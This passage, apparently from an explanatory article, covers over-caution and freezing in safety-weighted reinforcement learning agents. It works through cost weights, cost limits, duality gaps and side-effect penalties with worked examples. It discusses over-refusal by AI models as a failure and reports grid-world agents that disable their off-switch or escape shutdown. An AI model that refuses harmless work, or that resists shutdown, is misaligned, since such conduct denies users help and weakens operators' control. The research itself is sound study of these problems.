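# Over-caution in safety-weighted agents: how heavy penalties on hazards cause freezing and loss of task competence

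## Reward, safety cost and what counts as over-caution

An artificial agent is over-cautious when it avoids hazards by giving up more of its task than the intended level of safety requires. A robot may take a long detour around a danger when a short one would be enough, or an AI assistant may refuse a harmless request. In the extreme case, called freezing, the agent stops, oscillates in place or refuses, and makes no progress on the task. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem when it happens in crowds of pedestrians. Researchers also encounter freezing in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If they penalise dangerous behaviour heavily, the agent may freeze because doing nothing is often the surest way to avoid a penalty.

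Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a room with wet patches on the floor. The robot is the agent, and its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reward is a number the robot receives after each step, say ten points on delivery minus a little for every second. The return is the total reward over one attempt, or episode, often with later rewards discounted. Cost is a separate signal that counts safety violations, here one point for each moment a wheel is on a wet patch.

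This is close to the set-up of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated rooms for research on safe learning, introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). Robots drive to a goal, press a button or push a box among danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. By default, the cost is 1 at any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

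Suppose the delivery robot has only four policies to choose from, with these invented numbers:

| Policy | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 4 |
| Short detour | 9 | 1 |
| Long way round | 7 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

The null policy is to do nothing, so the agent stands still. It is a baseline throughout the subject because an agent that scores no better has contributed nothing to its task.

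### Two ways to ask for safety

A designer can subtract the cost from the return after multiplying it by a cost weight, λ. Write J_R for a policy's expected return and J_C for its expected cost. The agent then maximises

J_R − λJ_C.

The robot in the example drives straight across when λ is below one third, takes the short detour when λ is between one third and 2, and goes the long way round when λ is above 2. No weight makes standing still the best choice in this room, because the long way round is useful and has no safety cost. If every useful route had some safety cost, a high enough weight would make standing still the best choice.

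In this scheme, the designer never states how many wet patches are acceptable. Ray and colleagues object to the scheme because nobody can check before training which weight corresponds to the level of safety they have in mind. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything.

The alternative is to state the acceptable amount directly, as a cost limit d, and ask for the highest return within it. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot and the hazards are), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, one or more cost functions with their limits, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks later rewards and costs. "Markov" means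 that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a policy π, with reward r_t and cost c_t at step t,

J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t],

where E is the average over all the ways an episode can go. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost stays within the limit. With d = 1, the delivery robot should take the short detour.

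The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally have a terrible episode. A designer who cares about those episodes can instead limit, for example, the probability that an episode's total safety cost exceeds a threshold. "The intended level of safety" must mean whichever of these limits the designer wanted.

The two schemes are closely related. Many algorithms enforce a cost limit d by maximising J_R − λ(J_C − d), raising λ while the cost is above d and lowering it while the cost is below. Here λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. For a fixed λ, λd is a constant, so the best policy is the same as under the plain weighted sum. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*,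 note that a designer who knew the optimal multiplier could solve the constrained problem with a fixed weighted sum, but that finding the multiplier may be as hard as the learning problem itself. Designers who guess have a reason to guess high. *CSPO* (2026) points out that for smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess cost, exact agreement with the constrained problem typically requires the coefficient to grow without bound, and that the large coefficients used in practice can lead to overly conservative behaviour.

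### The reference point

The unconstrained return is the wrong baseline for judging over-caution, because some of it may be out of reach for any safe policy. Ray and colleagues compared algorithms over 18 Safety Gym environments and found that one standard method, PPO-Lagrangian, nearly met its cost limit while achieving 24% of the return of the same algorithm without any safety term. That result does not show over-caution, since a safe policy may have had to give up some of the missing 76%.

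The right reference is the best return achievable at the intended safety level:

V*(d) = the maximum of J_R(π) over all policies with J_C(π) ≤ d.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a close counterpart to V*(d) for agents that must stay inside a safe set of states: the maximum expected return that a safe policy can accrue. An agent is over-cautious when it meets the limit but earns less than V*(d) because it avoids hazards more than the limit requires. With d = 1, the delivery robot's reference return is 9. It loses 2 points to over-caution by going the long way round and all 9 by standing still.

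A robot with λ = 3 would take the long way round, which is what its training objective rewards. If its designer intended d = 1, the robot is still over-cautious, because λ was set too high.

Low cost does not prove that an agent is over-cautious either. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with many different weights and plotted the return-cost frontier, the set of policies for which no other policy has both higher return and lower cost. Where the frontier is flat, an agent can lower its cost with almost no loss of return. On a task of driving in circles with a cost limit of 25, one of their agents had a cost of 4.75 and a return of 45.2, while another had a cost of 23.4 and a return of 46.1. The first agent stayed far below the limit, and its return was only about 2% lower.

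Where return rises steeply with the permitted cost, staying far below the limit sacrifices much of the return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results for a goal-reaching task with a cost limit of 20. The paper's own method had a return of 23.41 at a cost of 18.50, while a rival, RLSF, had a return of 5.78 at a cost of 8.20. RLSF therefore gave up about three quarters of the return that was possible within the limit. Its return may still have been close to the best available at that cost, since Spoor and colleagues got a return of 5.80 at a cost of 8.49 on a goal task from the same suite when they aimed for a limit of 10. An agent can thus be on the frontier between return and cost and still be over-cautious, if nobody chose that trade-off.

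Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a further drop in cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. If d sits at that point, an agent that leaves part of its cost allowance unused loses return without becoming meaningfully safer. But if the designer set d too high, the "over-cautious" agent may be the better one, so the definition of over-caution depends on the limit being set well.

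Some excess caution also comes from how the designer writes the constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) aimed to keep the probability of exceeding a cost threshold below 2%, using an inequality that holds for any distribution of costs. The trained agents ended up well below 2%, at some loss of reward. The paper separates "inequality slack", which arises because the inequality is stricter than the 2% target, from "optimizer slack", where the agent stays inside even the stricter boundary and forgoes reward. On an icy-lake task, 22 of 30 training runs showed both. Both are over-caution relative to the 2% target, but inequality slack is easier to justify, because assuming bell-shaped costs instead would have understated the true violation rate by up to six orders of magnitude.

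### Stopping that is not over-caution

If water covers the delivery robot's floor from wall to wall and the limit is zero, standing still is the best policy available. V*(d) then equals the return of the null policy, so the shortfall is zero and the stop is justified. A limit can also be impossible to meet. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models under worst-case constraints, notes that this happens when the budget is below the minimum achievable cost. The delivery robot would be in that position if it stood in a lane where forklifts drive, since waiting there has a safety cost of its own, and exceeding the limit would not count against it.

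Incapacity is harder to rule out, because an agent that never learned to steer will also fail to deliver and may touch few wet patches. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a button-pressing task that was difficult for every algorithm in the comparison. One of them, VICRL, cut the safety cost by 88% but finished with a reward of −14.12. Safety Gym's button task rewards movement towards the button. If this version does too, a robot that never moved would have scored about zero, so VICRL's lower score suggests a lack of skill at least as much as an excess of care.

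Testing an agent without hazards helps distinguish over-caution from inability. Safety Gym includes nine environments with no unsafe elements, so that researchers can check task ability first. An agent that fails there is incapable, while one that fails only among hazards may be over-cautious, though steering between hazards also takes more skill than crossing an empty floor. Comparing agents at the same limit helps too. When the preference-based study applied its limit of 20 to a button task and a box-pushing task, returns fell to near zero for all four methods, including one with access to the true cost. Such a widespread drop suggests a tight limit or a hard task, and is little evidence of over-caution in any one agent.

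The last case that can look like over-caution is a designer's deliberate choice to give up reward for more safety. If the owner of the delivery robot sets d = 0 because a fall would ruin the cargo, the long way round is correct, even though it loses 2 points. *SB-TRPO* (2025) suggests that a strict limit can sacrifice little reward. Raising the limit from 0 to 15 made the algorithms in its comparison less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving their rewards. On harder tasks, it improved rewards modestly but made the algorithms clearly less safe. Someone who thinks a limit is too strict is disagreeing with the designer's choice of d. A designer who picked λ = 3 without knowing what it would do hasn't deliberately chosen how much reward to give up for safety.

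### Degrees of over-caution

The mildest form of over-caution is a needless detour, where the agent completes the task but finishes late or uses extra resources. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a single-author preprint, describes grid-world robots whose learned aversions send them on long detours even when they can see the whole map and a safe route exists.

Over-caution can also leave a task only partly completed. In Safety Gym's goal task, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches one, so an over-cautious robot can keep moving yet reach only a few of the many goals possible. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the robotics literature has neglected such cases by treating freezing as something that happens only in very dense crowds. It cites a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while in another study robots did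 not literally freeze until the density reached 0.55. Its everyday example is an autonomous vehicle creeping across an intersection.

Oscillation counts as freezing because the robot moves but makes no progress. *Frozone* (2020), on robots among pedestrians, describes a robot that halts or oscillates indefinitely once its collision-avoidance module finds that every available velocity could lead to a collision. Howard gives a small example in which a robot always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lowest learned fear. From cell A, it steps to B, which has a fear value of 0.3. B's neighbours are two cells at 0.4 and cell A at 0.1, so the robot steps back to A and repeats the cycle forever. A small penalty for undoing the previous move breaks the loop.

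Howard calls a complete stop paralysis and detects it by counting planning cycles in which the robot has actions available but doesn't move and expected progress is negligible; many such cycles indicate paralysis. Some of Howard's examples involve no hazard, only near-ties between equally good routes. These belong with incapacity, since no safety requirement is restraining the robot. For a text-based agent, the counterpart of a complete stop is refusal. Refusing or abandoning a legitimate task is over-refusal if there was a safe way to advance it.

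### Two hard cases

Suppose the delivery robot's sensors fail halfway across the room and it stops. It is not being over-cautious, even if a person watching can see a dry path to the door, because V*(d) must cover only policies that use information the robot can get, and without working sensors it cannot reliably follow that path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) separates frozen robots, whose predictions block every path, from lost robots, which can no longer locate themselves, for instance because people hide the landmarks. A lost robot may still be able to find its position again by choosing where to move and where to point its camera. If the delivery robot could safely do this but stays put for an hour, it has become over-cautious, even though it was right to stop at first.

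A robot with working sensors can still be over-cautious if it overestimates a small risk. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route gives more reward and has a lower average cost, but carries a small chance of a cost far above the threshold. The long route gives less reward and has a fixed cost within the threshold. A risk-averse agent should take the long route, but the one in the experiment took neither. The paper attributes this to the agent overestimating the long route's cost and exploring too little to correct the estimate. Avoiding both routes was right given the agent's estimates, but it was over-cautious because the long route's actual cost was within the threshold. Bista's table of common failures also lists a cost estimate that exaggerates risk as a possible cause of a "uselessly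 conservative" policy, along with too large a multiplier.

The two verdicts are consistent, even though only one excuses the agent for what it does not know. The maze agent could have walked the long route to learn what it would lose by taking it, but the blind robot had no way to find out what it was missing. The judgement is harder when finding out is possible but dangerous. An agent that avoids a bridge it cannot safely test may be acting reasonably given what it does not know, and whether to call that over-caution depends on how much risk the designer would have accepted to learn more.

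### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on over-caution comes from theory, controlled experiments, benchmarks and observation of deployed systems. Theory can prove that inactivity scores best under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. In a controlled experiment the researcher changes only one thing, such as λ or d, which can establish a cause, though mostly in simulated rooms much simpler than a street. Benchmarks test many agents on the same tasks and can show how widespread a failure is, provided the scoring separates caution from incapacity, for example by counting only the tasks an agent completes without a violation. Observing vehicles and assistants in daily use shows how stopping burdens the people around them. V*(d) is hardest to establish for these systems, because an outside observer seldom knows what level of safety the operator intended or whether a safe way forward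 existed.

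## Theory: when doing nothing scores best

No cost weight could make the delivery robot stand still in the room described earlier, because one of its routes avoided every wet patch. Suppose instead that every route crosses some water. Crossing the room brings an expected return R and an expected cost C, both greater than zero, while the null policy brings zero of each. Under a cost weight λ, crossing scores R − λC and standing still scores 0, so crossing is the better choice only while

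λ < R/C.

The ratio R/C is the task reward the robot earns per unit of safety cost. If the designer sets the penalty per unit of safety cost higher than R/C, the robot scores best by staying where it is.

The λ at which a crossing stops being worthwhile depends on the ratio of its return to its cost, not on the absolute size of the danger. A crossing with a return of 10 and a cost of 2 reaches that threshold at λ = 5, and so does one with a return of 0.1 and a cost of 0.02, although it is a hundred times safer. Rescaling the rewards therefore moves the threshold. If a designer reuses λ = 4 on a task that gives half the reward for the same delivery, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5, so λ is now well above it instead of just below.

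Doing nothing can have a nonzero return or cost. If the null policy has return R₀ and cost C₀, the threshold becomes (R − R₀)/(C − C₀), as long as acting has a higher cost than waiting. A robot that loses a tenth of a point per second over a 60-second episode gets −6 by standing still. If crossing still returns 10, the threshold rises from 5 to 8. Penalizing delay therefore makes freezing less likely, but it also makes hazardous shortcuts more attractive.

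The threshold also applies outside robot navigation. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and every action other than a designated baseline carries a positive penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026) prove in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the baseline then always scores best once the penalty's weight reaches the largest ratio of utility gain to penalty.

### Three routes and one weight

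Most tasks offer more than one way of acting. Suppose the robot can choose between a fast route, a detour and standing still, with these invented numbers:

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −16 |
| Detour | 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast route beats the detour while 10 − 2λ is greater than 6 − 0.5λ, which holds until λ is about 2.67. The detour beats standing still until λ = 6/0.5 = 12. Any weight between 2.67 and 12 makes the detour the best choice, so the designer has a wide margin for error. Without the detour, or before the robot has discovered it, standing still would score best above λ = 5.

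If the detour's return is lowered from 6 to 2, the robot never takes it at any weight, even though it still has a quarter of the fast route's cost and a designer might well want it. The fast route scores higher than the detour at every λ below 5, and standing still scores higher than the detour at every λ above 4. The robot therefore takes the fast route at every weight up to 5 and stands still at every higher weight, so a designer who raises λ gradually sees it go from reckless to frozen without ever being moderately careful.

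A plot of return against cost explains the jump. The straight line from standing still (cost 0, return 0) to the fast route (cost 2, return 10) passes through a return of 2.5 at a cost of 0.5. At that cost, the original detour, with a return of 6, lies above the line, and the poorer one, with a return of 2, lies below it. Maximising J_R − λJ_C selects the policy on the highest line of slope λ, so a policy below the line joining two others is never selected for any λ. Later experiments measure the frontiers of trained agents by varying this weight, so they can miss useful policies that lie below such a line.

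A cost limit can produce an intermediate amount of risk, whereas a weight produces only the two extremes. With d = 0.5, the robot can take the fast route one time in four and stand still otherwise. Its average cost is then 0.5 and its average return is 2.5, more than the 2 it would earn by always taking the detour. So V*(0.5), the best return within the limit, is 2.5.

The designer may not want this solution. One trip in four has a cost of 2, four times the limit, and the other three deliver nothing. If the designer meant that no single trip should have a cost above 0.5, the detour is the right policy, and neither weighting the cost nor limiting its average will produce it.

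### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Weights and limits are more closely connected than the example suggests. For a given λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of J_R − λ(J_C − d) that any policy achieves. D(λ) is an upper bound on V*(d), the best return within the limit, because any policy within the limit has J_C ≤ d, so the added term never lowers its score. The most useful λ gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and V*(d).

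In the example with the poorer detour and d = 0.5, D(4) is 4, D(6) is 3, and the lowest bound is D(5) = 2.5. That equals the return from taking the fast route one time in four, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to take the same route every time, its best return within the limit would be 2, and the gap would be 0.5.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the same kind of mixing as the example. For any two policies, there is a third whose return and cost are weighted averages of theirs, so V*(d) is concave in d. Varying the weight therefore traces the same frontier as varying the limit, provided the frontier includes mixtures.

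This rules out one explanation for over-caution, that Lagrangian training must end in inactivity even when a useful policy exists within the limit. At the right multiplier, the best policy within the limit is among the top scorers. Paternain and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which two bridges lead to a goal. The agent gets 10 points at the goal and loses 1 for each step elsewhere, and it has to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, which means a longer walk. The trained agent learned to cross by the safe bridge. Standing still would have scored poorly anyway, because the agent loses a point for each step it spends away from the goal.

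A guarantee that the best policy is among the top scorers still allows it to tie with worse ones. In the route example at λ = 5, taking the fast route always, never or one time in four scores exactly zero before the constant λd is added. The best policy therefore ties with the null policy, and the weight gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that such ties arise in quite ordinary tasks. Their agent moves between a central region and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. The best policy is to choose between the available moves with equal probability at every step. No pair of weights, one for each outer region, singles out that policy. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to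 the centre as often as it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding outer region. If both are exactly 1, every policy gets the same score.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the multipliers while the agent is working. In a run of 1,000 short stretches, the agent kept switching between policies that each broke the requirements, yet the time it spent in the outer region they plotted averaged exactly a third. In the route example, the multiplier would hover around 5, and the robot would take the fast route when the multiplier was below 5 and stand still when it was above. If a designer stopped training while the multiplier was above 5 and kept the current policy, the robot would never move, even though the process as a whole was solving the problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore warn against assuming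 that the policy at the last training step is close to the best one. Averaging all the policies from training would also work in principle, but storing every version of a large network is impractical.

The theorem also does not establish whether a learning algorithm will find the top-scoring policy for a given λ. Computing D(λ) requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and training can settle on an inactive policy even at a suitable weight. In the two-bridge world, using an exact route-finding algorithm at each step reduced the gap to practically zero. Using a single step of ordinary policy learning instead reduced it more slowly and, in theory, only to within some distance of zero.

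The result also holds exactly only if the agent can represent any policy. For a neural network, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by an amount proportional to how badly the network approximates the best policy. They acknowledge that most networks in use output only an average action and sometimes a spread, which is not flexible enough for the guarantee to apply. When they forced the two-bridge agent to treat each very large block of cells as a single cell, it could not learn a successful policy.

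The result also assumes that the probabilities of moving from state to state are fixed. The guarantee doesn't extend to *robust* methods, which plan for the worst case within a range of possible probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Designers who use robust methods to guard against errors in their model of the world therefore can't be sure that any multiplier will recover the best policy within the limit.

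For a designer who picks λ by hand, the guesswork remains, since the proof that a right weight exists does not reveal its value.

### Inflated costs and distant rewards

An agent can freeze even when λ is well below R/C by the designer's calculation. The agent acts on its own discounted estimates of return and cost, which can differ from the values the designer used.

Suppose the agent overestimates every cost by a factor k. It then compares R with λkC, just as if the designer had multiplied λ by k. In the original detour example, the robot should take the detour when λ is below 12, so it should move at λ = 5. If it believes all costs are three times their true size, the threshold drops to 4 and it stays put. The error would not be visible in the value of λ. Robots in crowds face a version of this problem because their uncertainty about where pedestrians will be grows the further ahead they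 predict.

Stating a cost limit does not prevent the error. An agent that overestimates cost threefold and must stay within 0.5 behaves as though the limit were about 0.17. It estimates that the detour's cost is 1.5, so it takes the detour one time in three and earns 2 instead of 6. An adjustable multiplier λ can correct the error, but only if the algorithm adjusts it using a count of actual violations. If the algorithm uses the same inflated estimates, it keeps raising λ in response to costs that don't exist.

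An overestimate that affects only one route is harder to spot, because the agent may look competent elsewhere. The maze agent from the previous section avoided the long, safe route because of such an overestimate.

Discounting lowers the threshold when the danger comes early and the reward late. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both return and cost, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its undiscounted value, while a wet patch directly in front of the robot counts almost in full. If the water were next to the goal, discounting would shrink reward and cost together and leave the threshold unchanged. Water beyond the goal would raise the threshold and make the robot less careful.

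The effect can be large. Suppose the fast route takes 100 steps, the detour takes 200, and the water on both lies within the first few steps. The fast route's return then shrinks from 10 to about 3.7, and the detour's from 6 to about 0.8. Standing still now beats the fast route once λ exceeds 1.83, instead of 5. The detour also now lies below the line between the other two policies, so no weight selects it. If a designer chose λ = 4 from the undiscounted table, expecting the robot to take the detour, the robot would never move.

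If a late parcel is worth less to the designer, discounting is appropriate. But a designer who chose a discount factor of 0.99 to make training easier, and who doesn't mind slow delivery, has made the robot more cautious than intended without changing λ.

### Limits of zero

A cost limit of zero removes the trade-off. In the three-route example, d = 0 rules out both the fast route and the detour, leaving only standing still. It would rule out the detour even if the detour's cost were 0.0001. If waiting is safe and every movement carries some risk, however small, only the null policy satisfies a limit of zero.

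Limits just above zero are little better. With the original detour and d = 0.01, the robot can take the detour only one time in fifty, for an average return of 0.12. When cost is a count of violations, the zero-gap theorem does not cover d = 0, because Slater's condition requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and a count can't be negative.

The case for zero limits depends on what the cost represents. *SB-TRPO* argues that a positive limit d suits wear and tear or battery use, where some cost is acceptable, but makes no sense for a robot colliding with a person, because no number of catastrophes is acceptable. The paper also objects that positive limits confuse what the designer wants with a setting that people tune until training works. For instance, a limit of 25 in a benchmark may reflect what the algorithms can handle more than what anyone considers safe.

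A limit of zero also has a mathematical advantage. An average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if practically all of them are zero. A policy with an expected cost of zero therefore avoids violations in every episode, apart from events of probability zero, and it can't meet the limit by taking a risk on one trip in four. *SB-TRPO* uses this fact to replace the requirement that no violation ever occurs, which is very hard to check, with an ordinary constraint on expected cost.

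Part of the reply comes from the same paper. Algorithms that insist on zero safety violations at every update tend to get stuck near policies with few violations and little task success, because any improvement would temporarily increase violations. The paper's own algorithm requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible reduction in violations, and uses the rest of the update to increase reward. This objection applies to the training method and not to the zero limit itself.

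The more basic objection is that a zero limit can rule out all useful behaviour. A car on a public road always has some chance of a collision, since other drivers can hit it, so a literal limit of zero on collisions would keep it parked. *SB-TRPO* gives both collisions and speed violations as examples of things that must never happen, but the car can rule out only speed violations, because it controls its own speed. Zero is a sensible limit when a useful policy with no violations exists. Otherwise, the designer has to tolerate some risk or accept a machine that does nothing, and setting d = 0 without checking whether such a policy exists amounts to accepting the idle machine.

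### Penalties on side effects

So far the designer has known which events to count as costs, but often nobody can list them all in advance. A robot told to carry boxes may break a vase that its designer never thought to mention. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for its objective, so breaking the vase is a side effect, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not.

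One response is to penalise the agent for its impact in general, without naming particular hazards. The usual yardstick is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This gives the null policy a privileged position, and the effect is easiest to see in attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the real task. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to collect for that goal from now on if it takes action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

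Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises the modified reward

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s).

Scale(s) is a normalising term, here the sum of Q_i(s, ∅) over all auxiliary goals. The penalty grows with how much an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. Smashing a vase makes every goal involving the vase unattainable, so the penalty for it is large.

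If a is ∅, every term of the sum is zero, so doing nothing incurs no penalty in any state, whatever the auxiliary goals. Useful actions usually do incur one. The forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers an agent whose auxiliary goals include every computable goal. It proves that if doing nothing does not maximise the agent's own goal, any plan that does must change the attainable value of some other goal. Every useful plan then has a positive penalty, which is the condition for an R/C threshold to exist. The proof does not apply to a small set of auxiliary goals, because a useful action might leave all of them unchanged.

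Turner and colleagues encountered this threshold in their experiments. Their agents moved around small grid worlds and received 1 point for reaching a goal, which ended the episode in most of the worlds. After the episode ends, the agent can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty for finishing equals Scale(s) and their ratio is 1. This makes R/C = 1 and the modified reward for reaching the goal 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. The penalty for completing the task stopped it, and that penalty would have applied even if the agent had disturbed nothing on the way.

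The agents did well below the threshold. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 and 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, and tested whether an agent could avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, or blocking a pallet. A planning agent using the full version of the method achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, while an agent with no penalty failed in three. Leaving the task unfinished in the off-switch world was the best outcome rather than over-caution, because the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch.

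A simpler version, which learned without a model of the world, left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those weights it never reached a goal anywhere. When the discount factor was low, the auxiliary goals depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, and ordinary steps brought a substantial penalty.

Relative reachability is an older relative of this method. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, ask how easily the agent can still reach each possible state of the world, compared with a baseline state. If ρ(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, the penalty for being in state x instead of the baseline state b is

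(1/|S|) Σ_s max(ρ(b; s) − ρ(x; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains count for nothing.

That difference affects how easily an agent freezes. Relative reachability does not penalize an action that closes off no options. If ρ records only whether the agent can reach a state, and not how long it takes, then no penalty weight makes doing nothing score best in a world where the agent can undo everything. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, so picking up a useful tool can bring a penalty. Turner and colleagues defend this by pointing out that an agent that escapes shutdown gains options, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the escape. In their tests, both relative reachability and a version of their own method that ignored gains failed the off-switch world. Penalizing gains protects against this failure,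 but it also widens the range of actions that can score worse than doing nothing.

These methods use a weighted penalty because an agent strictly required to keep its starting state reachable could never break an egg to make an omelette, however large the reward. With a weighted penalty, Krakovna and colleagues point out, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small gain from walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This only works if λ falls between the two ratios of reward to penalty.

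### The dispute over baselines

Researchers disagree about what "doing nothing" should mean, and each answer creates its own odd incentives.

| Baseline | The penalty compares the present with | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was when the agent began | The agent interferes with changes it did not cause |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the results of its own task |
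| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to undo harm it has set in motion |

When the baseline is the starting state, an agent can be penalized even for doing nothing, because the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, where a dish disappears for good when a customer eats it. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt even though it gets no reward for doing so, so the penalty makes it interfere instead of freeze.

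The inaction baseline removes that incentive but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. So the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each action only once and gives no penalty for doing nothing at any step, even after the agent has changed the world. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a conveyor belt that will later drop it, the agent has to compare two predicted futures instead of two present states.

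Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reply in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Krakovna's group later proposed permitting all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every state in which its task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the finished task may also outweigh the penalties for other side effects, that many tasks have no finishing point, and that the agent would have a reason to resist being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

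They also question whether inaction is a safe reference. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but for a system driving a car on a motorway it probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline still treats letting go of the wheel as harmless at every moment, so a high weight favours an action that is useless and dangerous. Krakovna acknowledges a related problem, that some agents have no meaningful "do nothing" action. Designers could instead use a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline, but Lindner and colleagues warn that building one takes time and is not always feasible.

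### Whether such agents can do useful work

The stronger objection to impact penalties is that there may be no penalty weight that prevents harm without also making the agent inactive. Lindner and colleagues consider environments in which small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Crossing a street, for example, may change the details of next month's weather. Almost every action then has an enormous impact compared with staying still. They argue that the agent will do nothing unless λ is small, and that when λ is small the agent may cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from chaotic but harmless ones.

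Suppose a harmless errand and a destructive one each earn 10 points, but the harmless one has a penalty of 100 and the destructive one has a penalty of 105. The harmless errand is worth doing when λ is below 0.1, and the destructive one when λ is below about 0.095. To get an agent that is both useful and safe, a designer would have to set λ between about 0.095 and 0.1.

On this argument, better prediction makes the problem worse. An agent with a crude model of the world doesn't foresee the change in the weather and so isn't penalized for it, while a very capable agent foresees it and does nothing. One suggested remedy is to describe the world to the agent only in broad terms, so that trivial differences are left out. Lindner and colleagues answer that chaotic effects can show up in broad descriptions too, and that an advanced system may develop its own finer description.

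*Towards a New Impact Measure* takes a more favourable view of small budgets. It sets the unit of permitted impact using a tiny reference action, such as making a single paperclip, and treats freezing as an acceptable fallback. By design, if the measured unit is zero, every action gets a prohibitive penalty, so the agent stops and its operators can switch it off. Whether the agent is over-cautious depends on how much useful work it can do within such a small budget, which the proof that inaction carries no penalty does not show.

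Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent begins to do its job, so that the designer errs on the side of a useless agent instead of a harmful one. This is plausible in their grid worlds, where pushing a crate into a corner closes off far more than an ordinary step does, so a wide range of weights allows the step but deters the push. But those worlds are tiny, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Lindner and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often real tasks are as sensitive as the weather. If a task is that sensitive, lowering λ step by step offers little protection, because the first weight at which the agent moves at all may already be low enough for it to do damage.

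## How evaluations separate safety from inactivity

When a heavy penalty makes standing still the best-scoring behaviour, a safety test that only counts violations will not reveal the problem, because an agent that never moves commits none.

Suppose a tester gives three agents the same 100 deliveries, with these invented results:

| Agent | Delivered safely | Delivered with a violation | Violation, no delivery | Neither |
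|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 55 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Useful | 82 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

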